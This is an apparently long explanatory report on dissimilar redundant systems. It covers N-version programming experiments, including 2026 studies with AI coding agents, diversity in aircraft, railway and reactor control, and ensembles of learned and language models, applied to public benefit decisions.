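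Hatton also believed that the advantage of voting would grow as the individual programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time. The factor fell from 19 to 7 after the four worst were removed, then rose unevenly, reaching 47 without the nine worst. The NASA data suggested the opposite of Hatton's view. Eckhardt and colleagues had run their versions under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures, and the factor ranged from about 2 to 64. It was lowest in the condition where single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is very difficult to predict whether the factor will rise or fall as programs improve, and acknowledged that neither experiment was designed to answer the question.

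Hatton's comparison also depends on how much better one program becomes when it gets the budget for three, which these data don't measure. Knight and Leveson complained that only one university experiment, by Shimeall and Leveson, had compared N-version programming with spending the money on better testing or on mathematical proofs of correctness.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs, have made additional versions much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each configuration made one attempt. Forty-eight attempts passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. Of the other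 21, 12 produced no program in the required form, five produced programs that crashed immediately and four produced programs that gave wrong answers.

In the main test of a million cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, compared with six of the 27 in 1986. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 programs failed at least once, but the original table shows 21.) At least two of the new programs failed together on 429 cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 coincident failures, when fewer than three would be expected. Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for each language, but they also far exceed the expected numbers.

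Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that contains all three, but many of the agents' programs found the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a straight line, that circle is enormous even though a small one would contain them, so the program wrongly reports that they don't fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

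Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is plausible for two other conditions, where the specification doesn't say how to measure an angle and rounding makes the choice matter. It is less plausible for the circle condition, because three points either fit inside the circle or don't. The mistake looks more like the cosine error of 1986, in which programmers used a familiar formula where it didn't quite apply.

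Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, using a majority vote in each. Mean failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. For most groups, the benefit was smaller than the averages suggest.

Of the groups, 10,296 contain at least two of the 27 programs that never failed, so their majority vote was always correct whatever the third program did. Any one of those 27 programs would have worked just as well alone, but a buyer would not have known which ones they were. Choosing a group at random instead of a single program raises the chance of a perfect record from 56% to 68%.

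The large fall in the mean also depends on one program that failed on 10,469 cases. Without it, the mean is about 173 failures for one program and 123 for a group of three, so voting removes less than a third of failures instead of two-thirds. Protection against one very bad program is useful, but a longer acceptance test would provide it with less work. A program that fails on 1% of cases has roughly a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 random cases and almost no chance of passing 1,000.

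Voting helped much less with the circle mistake and others that affected the same inputs. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. Any group that includes at least two of these programs gets all 419 wrong, and there are 5,406 such groups, or 31.3% of the total. These cases are hard in terms of the difficulty function, and voting lowers the probability of error on them only from 37.5% for a single program to 31.3%.

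### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A single specification can't show how typical this is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) studied twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompts: a plain request for a solution, a request to reason step by step, and a request for something unconventional. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests.

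They compared the number of tests that both programs failed with the number expected by chance, for each pair of remaining programs that both made mistakes. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share 1.2 failures on average if the failures fell at random. The actual overlap was higher by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed. Part of this excess arises because some tests are harder than others, which the chance calculation ignores. This makes it harder to judge from the overlap how alike the models are, but shared failures make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

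Using different models reduced the excess by 0.36 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases. Changing the language had a moderate effect. Python programs, for instance, had an excess of 2.34 when compared with one another and 1.88 when compared with Java programs. Changing the prompt made a difference of only 0.03, even though one prompt asked for unusual solutions.

Nogueira and colleagues then calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if programs failed independently, and what share of that improvement the vote actually achieved. The table gives the results for votes among three programs.

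| What varies | Share achieved when it is the same for all three | Share achieved when it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Overall, the proportion of problems solved without any error rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with a vote among three and 0.91 among five. The choice of models mattered a good deal. Votes that combined programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone and 0.97 in its most reliable combination, with GPT-4.1-mini. The study did not include the largest frontier models, so these percentages may not hold for them.

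Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem about connected values in a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on overall properties, such as the grid's size, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Two such programs could look diverse on a short test and still fail together on a new input.

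### Leaving diversity to chance

The programmers in 1986 worked separately, and any differences between their programs arose by chance. Knight and Leveson contrasted this with hardware design, where engineers look for ways components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. A project manager could similarly tell software teams to use different methods. To check whether three points lie on a line, one team could measure an angle while another calculates the area of the triangle the points form. The angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on the order of the points, and a programmer might forget one of these cases. The area is zero in both, so the second team would have only one value to check.

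The 2026 experiments deliberately varied the systems, but mostly in ways that left the choice of method to the model. An agent that confuses two kinds of circle in Python can also confuse them in Rust. Using different models helped more than using different languages or prompts, presumably because the models don't all misunderstand the same things. None of these experiments assigned different methods to different developers, so they can't show how much better that would work.

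Designing differences in this way also requires someone to anticipate where the systems are likely to go wrong together. Cheap coding agents may help with this. Ron and colleagues suggest using shared faults to find and correct ambiguities in a specification. An agency could commission dozens of programs and have people work out the right answers for the claims on which they disagree before it chooses which systems to run. Two programs with the same circle mistake would have agreed, leaving the mistake undetected, whereas all 48 programs would have split 18 to 30 on each of the 419 cases.

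## How do aircraft, railways and nuclear plants use dissimilar systems?

Engineers who build dissimilar systems choose how the systems will differ and decide in advance what happens when the systems disagree. The second decision depends mostly on whether the machine has a safe state, a condition it can move to and stay in without causing an accident. A train can stop and a reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state (Sommerville, 2004), so it has to keep flying on whatever equipment still works.

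### Railway signals

Interlocking is the part of a signalling system that prevents conflicting train movements, such as two trains heading for the same stretch of track. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points, signals and traffic around Gothenburg. According to Knight and Leveson, the signals turned red if the programs gave different results. The trains can then stop before anyone knows which program was right, and a false alarm only delays them.

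Interlocking also suits comparison because most of its data are binary. A signal is on or off, so two correct programs won't differ through rounding, but they can still differ when more than one output is safe. In Bishop's example, two trains cannot both proceed and it is equally safe to hold either one, so two correct programs might hold different trains. Voting on each signal separately could then produce a combination that neither program produced, so the programs have to agree on a complete set of signals.

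Austria's Elektra railway interlocking gives its two channels different jobs. *The ELEKTRA Railway Signalling-System* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes how one channel works out the commands for signals and points, and a second, called a safety bag, checks them against a separate set of safety rules. The safety bag has its own specification and a smaller job, because it only has to recognise an unsafe route, not find the best one.

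### Shutting down a reactor

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. One drops rods into the reactor core and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Either mechanism can shut down the reactor by itself, so the computers never have to vote. Bishop adds that small numerical differences between the systems hardly matter here. In a borderline case it is acceptable either to shut down or to carry on, and if conditions get worse, the slower system will soon react too. However, either system can shut down the plant unnecessarily.

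US guidance is more detailed about what should differ. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), usually known as NUREG/CR-6303, distinguishes six kinds of diversity. It uses the term "design diversity" narrowly, for a difference in technical approach.

| Kind | What differs in a reactor | A counterpart at the housing agency |
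|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue circuits and digital computers | Written rules and a learned model |
| Equipment | Components from different manufacturers | Servers from different manufacturers |
| Functional | Dropping rods and injecting a neutron absorber | Calculating an award and checking for sudden drops in awards |
| Human | The people who design, build and test | Separate teams under separate managers |
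| Signal | The measurement that triggers a shutdown, such as neutron levels or coolant pressure | Employers' payroll reports and claimants' bank statements |
| Software | Programs by different teams | Programs by different teams |

Signal diversity would have been the most useful kind for HMRC, because a child's school attendance could have shown that a family was still in the country when travel records suggested it had left.

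In 2010, Wood and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory revised these categories in *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, or NUREG/CR-7007. They separated the manufacturer of the equipment from the type of processor, which made seven categories. They also grouped whole designs into three families by how different their technologies are. The first family combines analogue with digital equipment. The second combines two distinct digital technologies, such as a microprocessor and a programmable logic chip, and the third combines two microprocessors with different architectures. When the technologies are more similar, the designer has to add more differences of other kinds to compensate.

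The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gradually become more willing to accept alternatives to a diverse backup. Under its 1993 policy, if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one that would protect the plant. The Commission broadened this policy in May 2023, in its decision on the staff paper SECY-22-0076. An applicant still has to identify where a digital common-cause failure could do harm, but can now use risk estimates to decide how much protection each case needs. It can also rely on design techniques or preventive measures other than diversity if it shows that they are adequate. The justification has to be stronger where the risk is greater.

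The Commission kept a requirement for independent and diverse displays and manual controls in the main control room, although an applicant can propose an equally safe alternative. Operators can therefore normally act without relying on the digital system.

The Commission's staff also accept exhaustive testing in place of diversity, but only for a device so simple that engineers can test every possible combination of inputs and internal states. Few benefit systems could qualify, because sixty yes-or-no facts about a household allow about a billion billion combinations, and amounts in pounds add many more.

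### Flight controls on Airbus aircraft

Aircraft designers can still use a simple shutdown for functions the aircraft can manage without. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. Knight and Leveson explain that the system continuously compared the outputs and disconnected itself if they differed by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. The crew could then land safely using backup procedures.

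The A320, which entered service in 1988, needed more than this because its computers stand between the pilot's sidestick and the main control surfaces. In *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (2001), the designers say the system must never send a wrong signal and must always remain available. These demands conflict because a computer that shuts down to avoid sending a wrong signal is no longer available.

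Airbus meets the first demand by pairing a control channel with a monitoring channel in each computer, so that the computer checks itself, and the second by using five computers of two types. Brière and Traverse described these computers in a 1993 paper on the A320, A330 and A340. The two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), built by Thomson-CSF, used a Motorola processor. The three spoiler elevator computers (SECs), from SFENA and Aérospatiale, used an Intel processor. Each type has separate programs for control and monitoring, making four programs in all.

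The computers also have different specifications. According to *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*, the secondary computers' software is simpler and provides only critical functions. A mistake in an advanced ELAC feature therefore can't appear in a SEC that lacks that feature.

Control of the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, passes along a fixed sequence:

1. The second ELAC normally does the work.
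2. If it fails, the first ELAC takes over.
3. If both ELACs fail, a SEC takes over, and the pilots lose some automatic protections.
4. If every computer fails, the pilots can still steer for a while with mechanical controls for the rudder and the horizontal tail.

When a computer fails, an identical one takes over first, which is enough if a component has broken. The dissimilar computers take over only when both identical ones have failed. Airbus (2004) claimed no certification credit for the final, mechanical backup, because the computers had to meet the safety target without it. On the A380, Airbus replaced the mechanical backup with an electrical one.

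Even this design is vulnerable to an error in an algorithm that several computers share. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down twice within three minutes, injuring at least 119 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the aircraft's three air data units had sent false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. After a spike, the primary flight computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present at the end of that period, the computers could use it as valid data. All three primary computers used this algorithm, so switching control from one to another couldn't prevent the error.

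### Why Boeing wrote the 777's program once

Boeing used dissimilarity for narrower purposes in the 777. In *Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer* (1996), Yeh describes three identical computers, each with three lanes built around different processors: an AMD 29050, a Motorola 68040 and an Intel 80486. In each computer, one lane issues commands while the other two monitor it. The three computers exchange their proposed commands and use the middle value, which excludes a single wildly wrong one.

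All nine lanes run the same Ada source code, translated by different compilers. This protects against a design error in a processor or a mistake by a compiler, but a mistake in the source code reaches every lane. Boeing had first planned to have three teams write the code separately, but the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that Boeing no longer considered them independent. It dropped the plan and put the effort into one program.

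The 777 also has a direct mode, in which simpler electronics send the pilot's commands to the control surfaces without using the primary flight computers. Boeing therefore avoided relying on one program for everything, mainly by providing two different ways to control the aircraft rather than several versions of the same program.

### The Space Shuttle's backup

The Space Shuttle carried five computers of the same type. Four ran identical copies of IBM's primary software and checked one another. The fifth ran a backup that Rockwell had written separately, with only the functions needed to reach orbit or return safely. There was no vote between the two programs. If the primary software failed, an astronaut could press a button to give control to the backup.

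To be ready for this, the backup had to follow what the primary computers were doing by reading their data as it arrived. It also had to stop reading if the data looked wrong, or a fault could spread from one program to the other. The primary software let urgent tasks interrupt others, while the backup ran its tasks in fixed time slots, so IBM had to make parts of its software keep to a schedule that the backup could follow.

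On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first launch, the backup computer could not synchronise with the primary computers, so NASA postponed the launch by two days. In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981), John Garman, who worked on the software at NASA, traced the problem to an earlier change in the primary software. The change had created a chance of about one in 67 that the first computer to start would set its clock slightly wrong. The primary computers then sent some data one cycle too early, and the backup ignored it. Restarting the computers cleared the problem.

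The four primary computers had agreed with one another throughout because they all shared the timing error. The dissimilar backup exposed the error, but only because NASA had connected two programs that handled time differently. That connection, which four identical computers wouldn't have needed, stopped the launch.

### Ariane 5 had nothing different to switch to

The Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996 had two identical units for measuring its movement, and the same unprotected calculation stopped both. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin made protection unnecessary. That belief was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory but not for Ariane 5's.

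Ariane 5's specification required a computer to shut down after an error. This is reasonable on an A320, where a different type of computer can eventually take over. It did not put Ariane 5 in a safe state, because the rocket had no computer of a different type left to take over.

### The A320 software problem of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records, has the investigators' account. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor, and the investigation was continuing.

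Airbus (2025) announced in late November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to flight controls. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected ELACs before the aircraft flew again. The order covered some 6,000 aircraft, about 60% of the A320 family in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Most needed only the previous version of the software, but about 1,000 older ones needed a hardware change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that each of the roughly 550 affected US aircraft would need three hours of work, or $255 in labour.

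FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the faulty version as an update meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

It is still unclear how radiation and software combined. Radiation strikes at random and is unlikely to hit both ELACs on an aircraft in the same way at the same moment, so an identical copy should be a good backup. But if one version of the software or hardware handles corrupted data badly, every aircraft that carries it has the same weakness. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, suggested that the newer hardware might be easier to disturb, or that the newer software might act on a condition that corrupted data can trigger. He remained puzzled, partly because the regulators referred to replacing a computer as well as changing its software.

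In July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still called the ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) keeps the ban on the affected version, L104, but allows the older version and later approved ones.

The incident provides little evidence about the dissimilar SECs. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue reported a fault in the second ELAC's pitch control and replaced that computer. BEA, the French investigation bureau, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that this probably happened during a switch between ELACs. If so, control probably passed to a computer of the same type. BEA's short notice does not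 establish whether the switch helped cause the pitch-down or ended it.

Regulators did not accept the ability of three dissimilar computers to take over as a reason to let the aircraft keep flying. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. A backup can replace a lost function, but it can't undo damage that a wrong command has already caused.

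A benefits agency should be able to do better, because it doesn't have to act within a fraction of a second and can hold a letter for a day while a second system checks it. The return to L103+, the older ELAC software, also suggests keeping the previous version ready to run, which should cost little. The agency could then go back to it when an update goes wrong, provided the old version still works with current rules and equipment.

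### Which conditions hold for a benefit or loan decision?

Dissimilar systems have been easiest to use where the function is narrow. An interlocking system has to prevent certain combinations of train movements, and a reactor protection system has to detect when the reactor must shut down. Calculating someone's income for a month is similarly narrow, but deciding the whole claim also involves the household, the tenancy, savings and sometimes an official's judgement. The agency could therefore start by duplicating only the income calculation, where the payday fault occurs.

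The specification also has to be testable, so there must be a way to establish the right answer. Legislation and appeal rulings provide one for much of the arithmetic in benefits decisions. Loans are harder to test because a lender can see which borrowers fail to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Two lending models can therefore wrongly refuse the same applicants for years without anyone finding out.

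Bishop warns that relying heavily on separately written programs may produce software that conforms closely to the wrong specification. Where possible, he prefers systems that protect in different ways. He considers separately written programs most suitable where the requirements are well established and no such alternative exists, as in railway interlocking. For the agency, this favours a separate check for sudden losses of income over a second program that applies the same monthly rule.

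Neither decision has a safe state as good as a red signal. When the agency's systems disagree about an existing award, the closest equivalent is to keep paying it while a caseworker investigates. The claimant doesn't immediately lose rent money, but may later have to repay an overpayment. HMRC's scheme did the opposite when it suspended payments on the basis of a travel record. A new claimant has no payment to continue, so waiting can cause harm unless the agency makes a provisional payment. Refusing a loan is safe for the lender but not necessarily for the applicant, who may need the money for a car to get to work.

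A rule for handling disagreements between systems is harder to choose for public decisions, because different mistakes harm different people. Flight computers also recalculate many times a second, so a brief mismatch often disappears with the next measurements. If two benefit systems have different figures for someone's March wages, the mismatch will remain until someone corrects the records or the rules.

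### What operating records can show

Aircraft with dissimilar computers have flown for decades, so the arrangement is practical. It is much harder to show that dissimilarity itself prevented accidents, because these aircraft also have spare components, careful testing, regular maintenance and trained pilots, any of which could account for a good safety record.

The events are also extremely rare. Aviation regulators generally want a catastrophic failure of a system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If a fleet flies 100 million hours without one, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in 100 million, which is 30 times the target. Comparing Airbus with Boeing would not show whether writing the software several times helps, because there are too few relevant failures to separate its effect from those of all the other differences between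 their aircraft.

We have even less evidence of whether the Shuttle's backup system would have saved a mission, because crews never handed control to it in flight on any of the 135 missions.

Deliberately different programs can still share faults. Knight and Leveson cite a report by Taylor that engineers had found common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. This figure does not show how often those faults caused failures, or how many other faults the second programs caught.

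Better evidence would come from a log of every disagreement that also records which system was later found to be right and what the wrong one would have done by itself. The log would still miss cases in which both systems agreed on a wrong answer. An agency could find some of those by having people recheck a random sample of claims on which its systems agreed.

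## When does combining different learned models beat using the best one?

Programs for railway signals and reactors calculate answers that follow from a specification, whereas a learned model estimates its answer from past examples and so is often slightly wrong even when it has no fault. Combining learned models can therefore cancel out ordinary errors as well as guard against faults. Whether the combination beats the best single model depends on how accurate the other models are and whether they make mistakes on the same cases.

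### Why an average can beat its members

Suppose the agency wants to predict how many weeks a seasonal worker will be without work. Three models predict 8, 11 and 14 weeks, and the true figure is 10. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7, but the average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that the spread of the predictions accounts exactly for the difference. The spread is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average, here (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, and 7 − 6 = 1. In general,

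squared error of the average = average squared error − spread.

This result follows because each model's error is the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, plus the difference between the average prediction and the truth. When the errors are squared and averaged over the models, the cross terms cancel because the models' differences from the average add up to zero. The result also holds for weighted averages if the weights are nonnegative and add up to one.

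The spread is never negative, so the averaged prediction does at least as well as the individual models do on average, but it can do worse than the best one. In the example, the model that predicted 11 weeks did as well alone as the average did. If it had predicted 10, it would have been exactly right, while the average would have been 10.67.

An agency can calculate the spread of its models' predictions before it knows the true answer. If the models disagree widely about a claim, at least some must be badly wrong, so caseworkers could look at those claims first. A small spread doesn't show that the models are right. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training examples for five small neural networks. Adding the example the networks disagreed about most, from 800 candidates, produced lower errors than adding one at random.

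### How quickly the benefit runs out

Suppose that each model's errors average out to zero and have variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n models is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². This simplifies to

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding models reduces only the second term. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that n models with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of models does no better than 1.67 independent ones.

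| Number of models | Equivalent independent models, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 1.67 |

The formula leaves out errors that every model makes in the same direction. If the agency's records understate how long seasonal workers go without work, every model trained on those records will predict too few weeks, and the average of their predictions will also be too low.

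It also assumes that the models are equally good. Suppose the errors of the agency's best model have a standard deviation of 10 and those of a second model have a standard deviation of 15. If the correlation between them is 0.6, a plain average of the two models has an error variance of 126, compared with 100 for the best model alone. The ideal weighting gives the second model only 7% of the weight and reduces the variance by less than 1%. If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance would be 81 with the plain average and 69 with the ideal weighting. A weaker second model is therefore worth adding mainly when its errors are unrelated to those of the best model.

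### Ways to make models differ

Two models trained in the same way on the same data may turn out almost identical, so researchers have developed several ways to make them differ. In bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, each model learns from its own random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The models are often decision trees, which sort cases through a series of tests. A random forest also restricts its trees to random subsets of the features, so one tree may rely on wages where another has to use rent and household size.

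Bagging and random forests make the individual trees worse but the combination better. Random forests generally outperform bagged trees, which outperform single trees, according to Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. A deep ensemble, by contrast, usually consists of large neural networks with the same design and training data, which differ only because of their random starting values and the chance involved in training.

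Negative correlation learning trains networks together and penalises them when their errors are correlated. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that the method uses Krogh and Vedelsby's formula. In effect, training rewards each network for increasing the spread of the networks' outputs.

All these techniques can work with a single dataset, but they don't correct what is wrong with it.

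### When more diversity makes things worse

Changing a model so that it disagrees with the others usually changes its own error as well, so Krogh and Vedelsby's formula doesn't imply that models should disagree as much as possible. If three models all correctly predict 10 weeks, changing one prediction to 8 increases the spread but makes the average wrong.

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested whether ten measures of diversity could predict how much a team of models would gain from combining its answers. In simulations where all the models were about equally accurate and every pair was about equally related, the measures closely tracked how much voting improved on the best single model, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 in absolute value.

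The results were much weaker on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker formed 14,700 teams of three models to classify breast tumours, giving each model in a team different measurements. No measure of diversity had a rank correlation above 0.38 with the gain from a majority vote, so knowing only how diverse a team was would have been little help in predicting whether it beat its best member.

One reason a majority vote can do worse than the best single model is that two wrong models can outvote a right one, as with the housing systems that failed on overlapping groups of claims. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example in which three models are each right on 18 of 30 cases. The models' errors are slightly negatively correlated and all three are never wrong on the same case, but the vote is right on only 17 cases.

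The number of times two models were wrong together sometimes predicted the accuracy of the vote better than measures of disagreement did. Its correlation with that accuracy was −0.95 for bagged neural networks that classified speech sounds, and −0.43 for simpler models on the same data.

Abe and colleagues trained nearly 600 ensembles of neural networks, encouraging disagreement among the networks in some and discouraging it in others. Encouraging disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. They say this is partly because large networks are right and confident on most cases, so pressure to disagree mainly spoils correct predictions. Discouraging disagreement often did no harm.

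They also formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Combining different designs gave slightly better results than combining copies of one design, but using more powerful networks helped far more, even though those networks were more alike. This is strong evidence about average accuracy. An agency that mainly fears a rare fault shared by every model might still reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to get models that differ in more than their starting values.

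### Mixing language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agency can get some diversity by asking a single model the same question several times. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) proposed collecting answers from several models and having another model combine them into one. It reported that answers from several different models consistently gave better results than repeated answers from one model.

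Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, found the opposite with the same six models. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one written by GPT-4. The mixture of six models won 59.1% of comparisons, while six answers from the strongest model, combined in the same way, won 65.7%. Alone, the strongest model won 53.1% and the weakest 25.4%, so the mixture included some much worse answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier study tested repeated sampling with a weaker model.

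They then tried three small models that specialised in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each subject, six answers from the specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tested. This comparison assumes the user knows which specialist to ask. On a test that mixed the three subjects, two mixtures beat repeated answers from the best all-round model, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

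Mixing models of similar quality did not always help. Two models each scored about 66% on the general-knowledge test. Repeated answers from one raised the score to 69.0% and repeated answers from the other raised it to 71.3%, while a mixture of the two scored 70.7%.

Mixtures did better in some later tests. In *Best-of-∞* (2025), which studies voting with a very large number of answers, the best weighting of several models reached 93.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for the best single model. Finding good weights requires problems with known answers, and those weights may not suit new problems. When the researchers set the weights on one year's mathematics competition and tested them on the next year's, 106 of 165 three-model combinations matched or beat their strongest member.

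Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that combining models rarely beat using the best one unless there was a strong indication of which model to use for each question. But when the models were of similar quality, a diverse mixture beat repeated answers from one model. A method that selects one of the models' answers cannot be right when they are all wrong, which happened on 5.2% of the open-ended mathematics questions. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a large group fails together.

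The agency's own work is closer to a test of legal knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so wrong votes were concentrated on one option. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to these shared errors, but the vote also counted weaker models equally with the best one. A smaller or weighted group might have done better.

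The difficulty, then, is often recognising the right answer among those the models have already produced. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) found a similar gap on seven multiple-choice tests. Its method asks the models disputed questions again in a different form and uses the new answers as further evidence, which improved on a single round of voting. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) instead addresses which models to include. It adds models according to how much information each provides beyond those already chosen, so a less accurate model can be preferable to a more accurate one that repeats the group's mistakes.

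If an agency knows which model is best on its own claims, asking that model several times is a sensible starting point. A mixture is worth using instead only if its models are of similar quality and fail on different claims, or if the agency has a reliable way to tell which answer to trust. An agency with few checked claims may not know which model is best. A mixture then protects it from relying entirely on a bad choice, even if the mixture doesn't beat the best model.

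### Do the models need separate data?

Suppose k institutions each use a different model, and an eligible applicant needs only one of them to decide correctly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) defines conjunctive error as the event that all k models are wrong about the same person. It studies how far the institutions can reduce this error if they all train on one dataset. Its results are theorems about yes-or-no decisions that have a correct answer.

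Let q be the probability that a model trained on a random sample of past cases gets a particular applicant wrong. If t institutions train on separate samples drawn independently, their errors on her are independent, so the probability that all t models get her wrong is q<sup>t</sup>. If q is 0.2, the probability that three institutions all get her wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

This calculation is for one person. Across all applicants, joint failures are more common than you would calculate from the average q, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If q is 1 for an applicant, separate samples don't help that applicant.

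When institutions train their models on the same sample, the models share its gaps. Suppose that one in 1,000 applicants lives on a boat and qualifies for help with mooring fees. A random sample of 1,000 past cases will contain no boat dwellers with probability 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If the sample contains none, nothing in the data distinguishes boat dwellers from people who don't qualify, and every model may reject them. A model could approve some unfamiliar applicants by guessing, but only a few if it must stay accurate overall.

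Training more models on this sample doesn't change the 37% probability of missing boat dwellers, but collecting more data lowers it, to 5% with 3,000 cases and 0.7% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues use this kind of gap to prove that, in the worst case, reducing the probability of joint failure below a target γ requires the dataset to grow by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). They warn that running several models on hard cases offers "false security" without independent data.

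The samples also have to cover the people who will later apply. If boat dwellers must apply on paper and every institution trains only on online applications, boat dwellers will be missing from every sample, however large.

Rerunning a learner on the same data can still help when its mistakes come from randomness in training, such as a neural network's random starting values. Cohen and colleagues show that rerunning is guaranteed to help if the learner is pointwise replicable. A learner is pointwise replicable, with parameter r, if, for every person, two versions trained on different samples with the same random choices make the same prediction with probability at least 1 − r.

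It may seem odd that such stability would help to produce different models. But if the prediction hardly depends on the sample, errors must come mostly from the random choices, and each new run makes new ones. When q is below one half, the probability that k runs on the same sample are all wrong is at most

(2q + √r)<sup>k</sup>,

for all but a fraction √r of possible samples. If q is 0.05 and r is 0.01, three runs are all wrong with probability at most 0.8%, and this holds for at least 90% of samples. For the rest, the theorem guarantees nothing. Learners this stable also need a great deal of data, so Cohen and colleagues consider training on separate samples more practical unless an institution needs the stability for other reasons.

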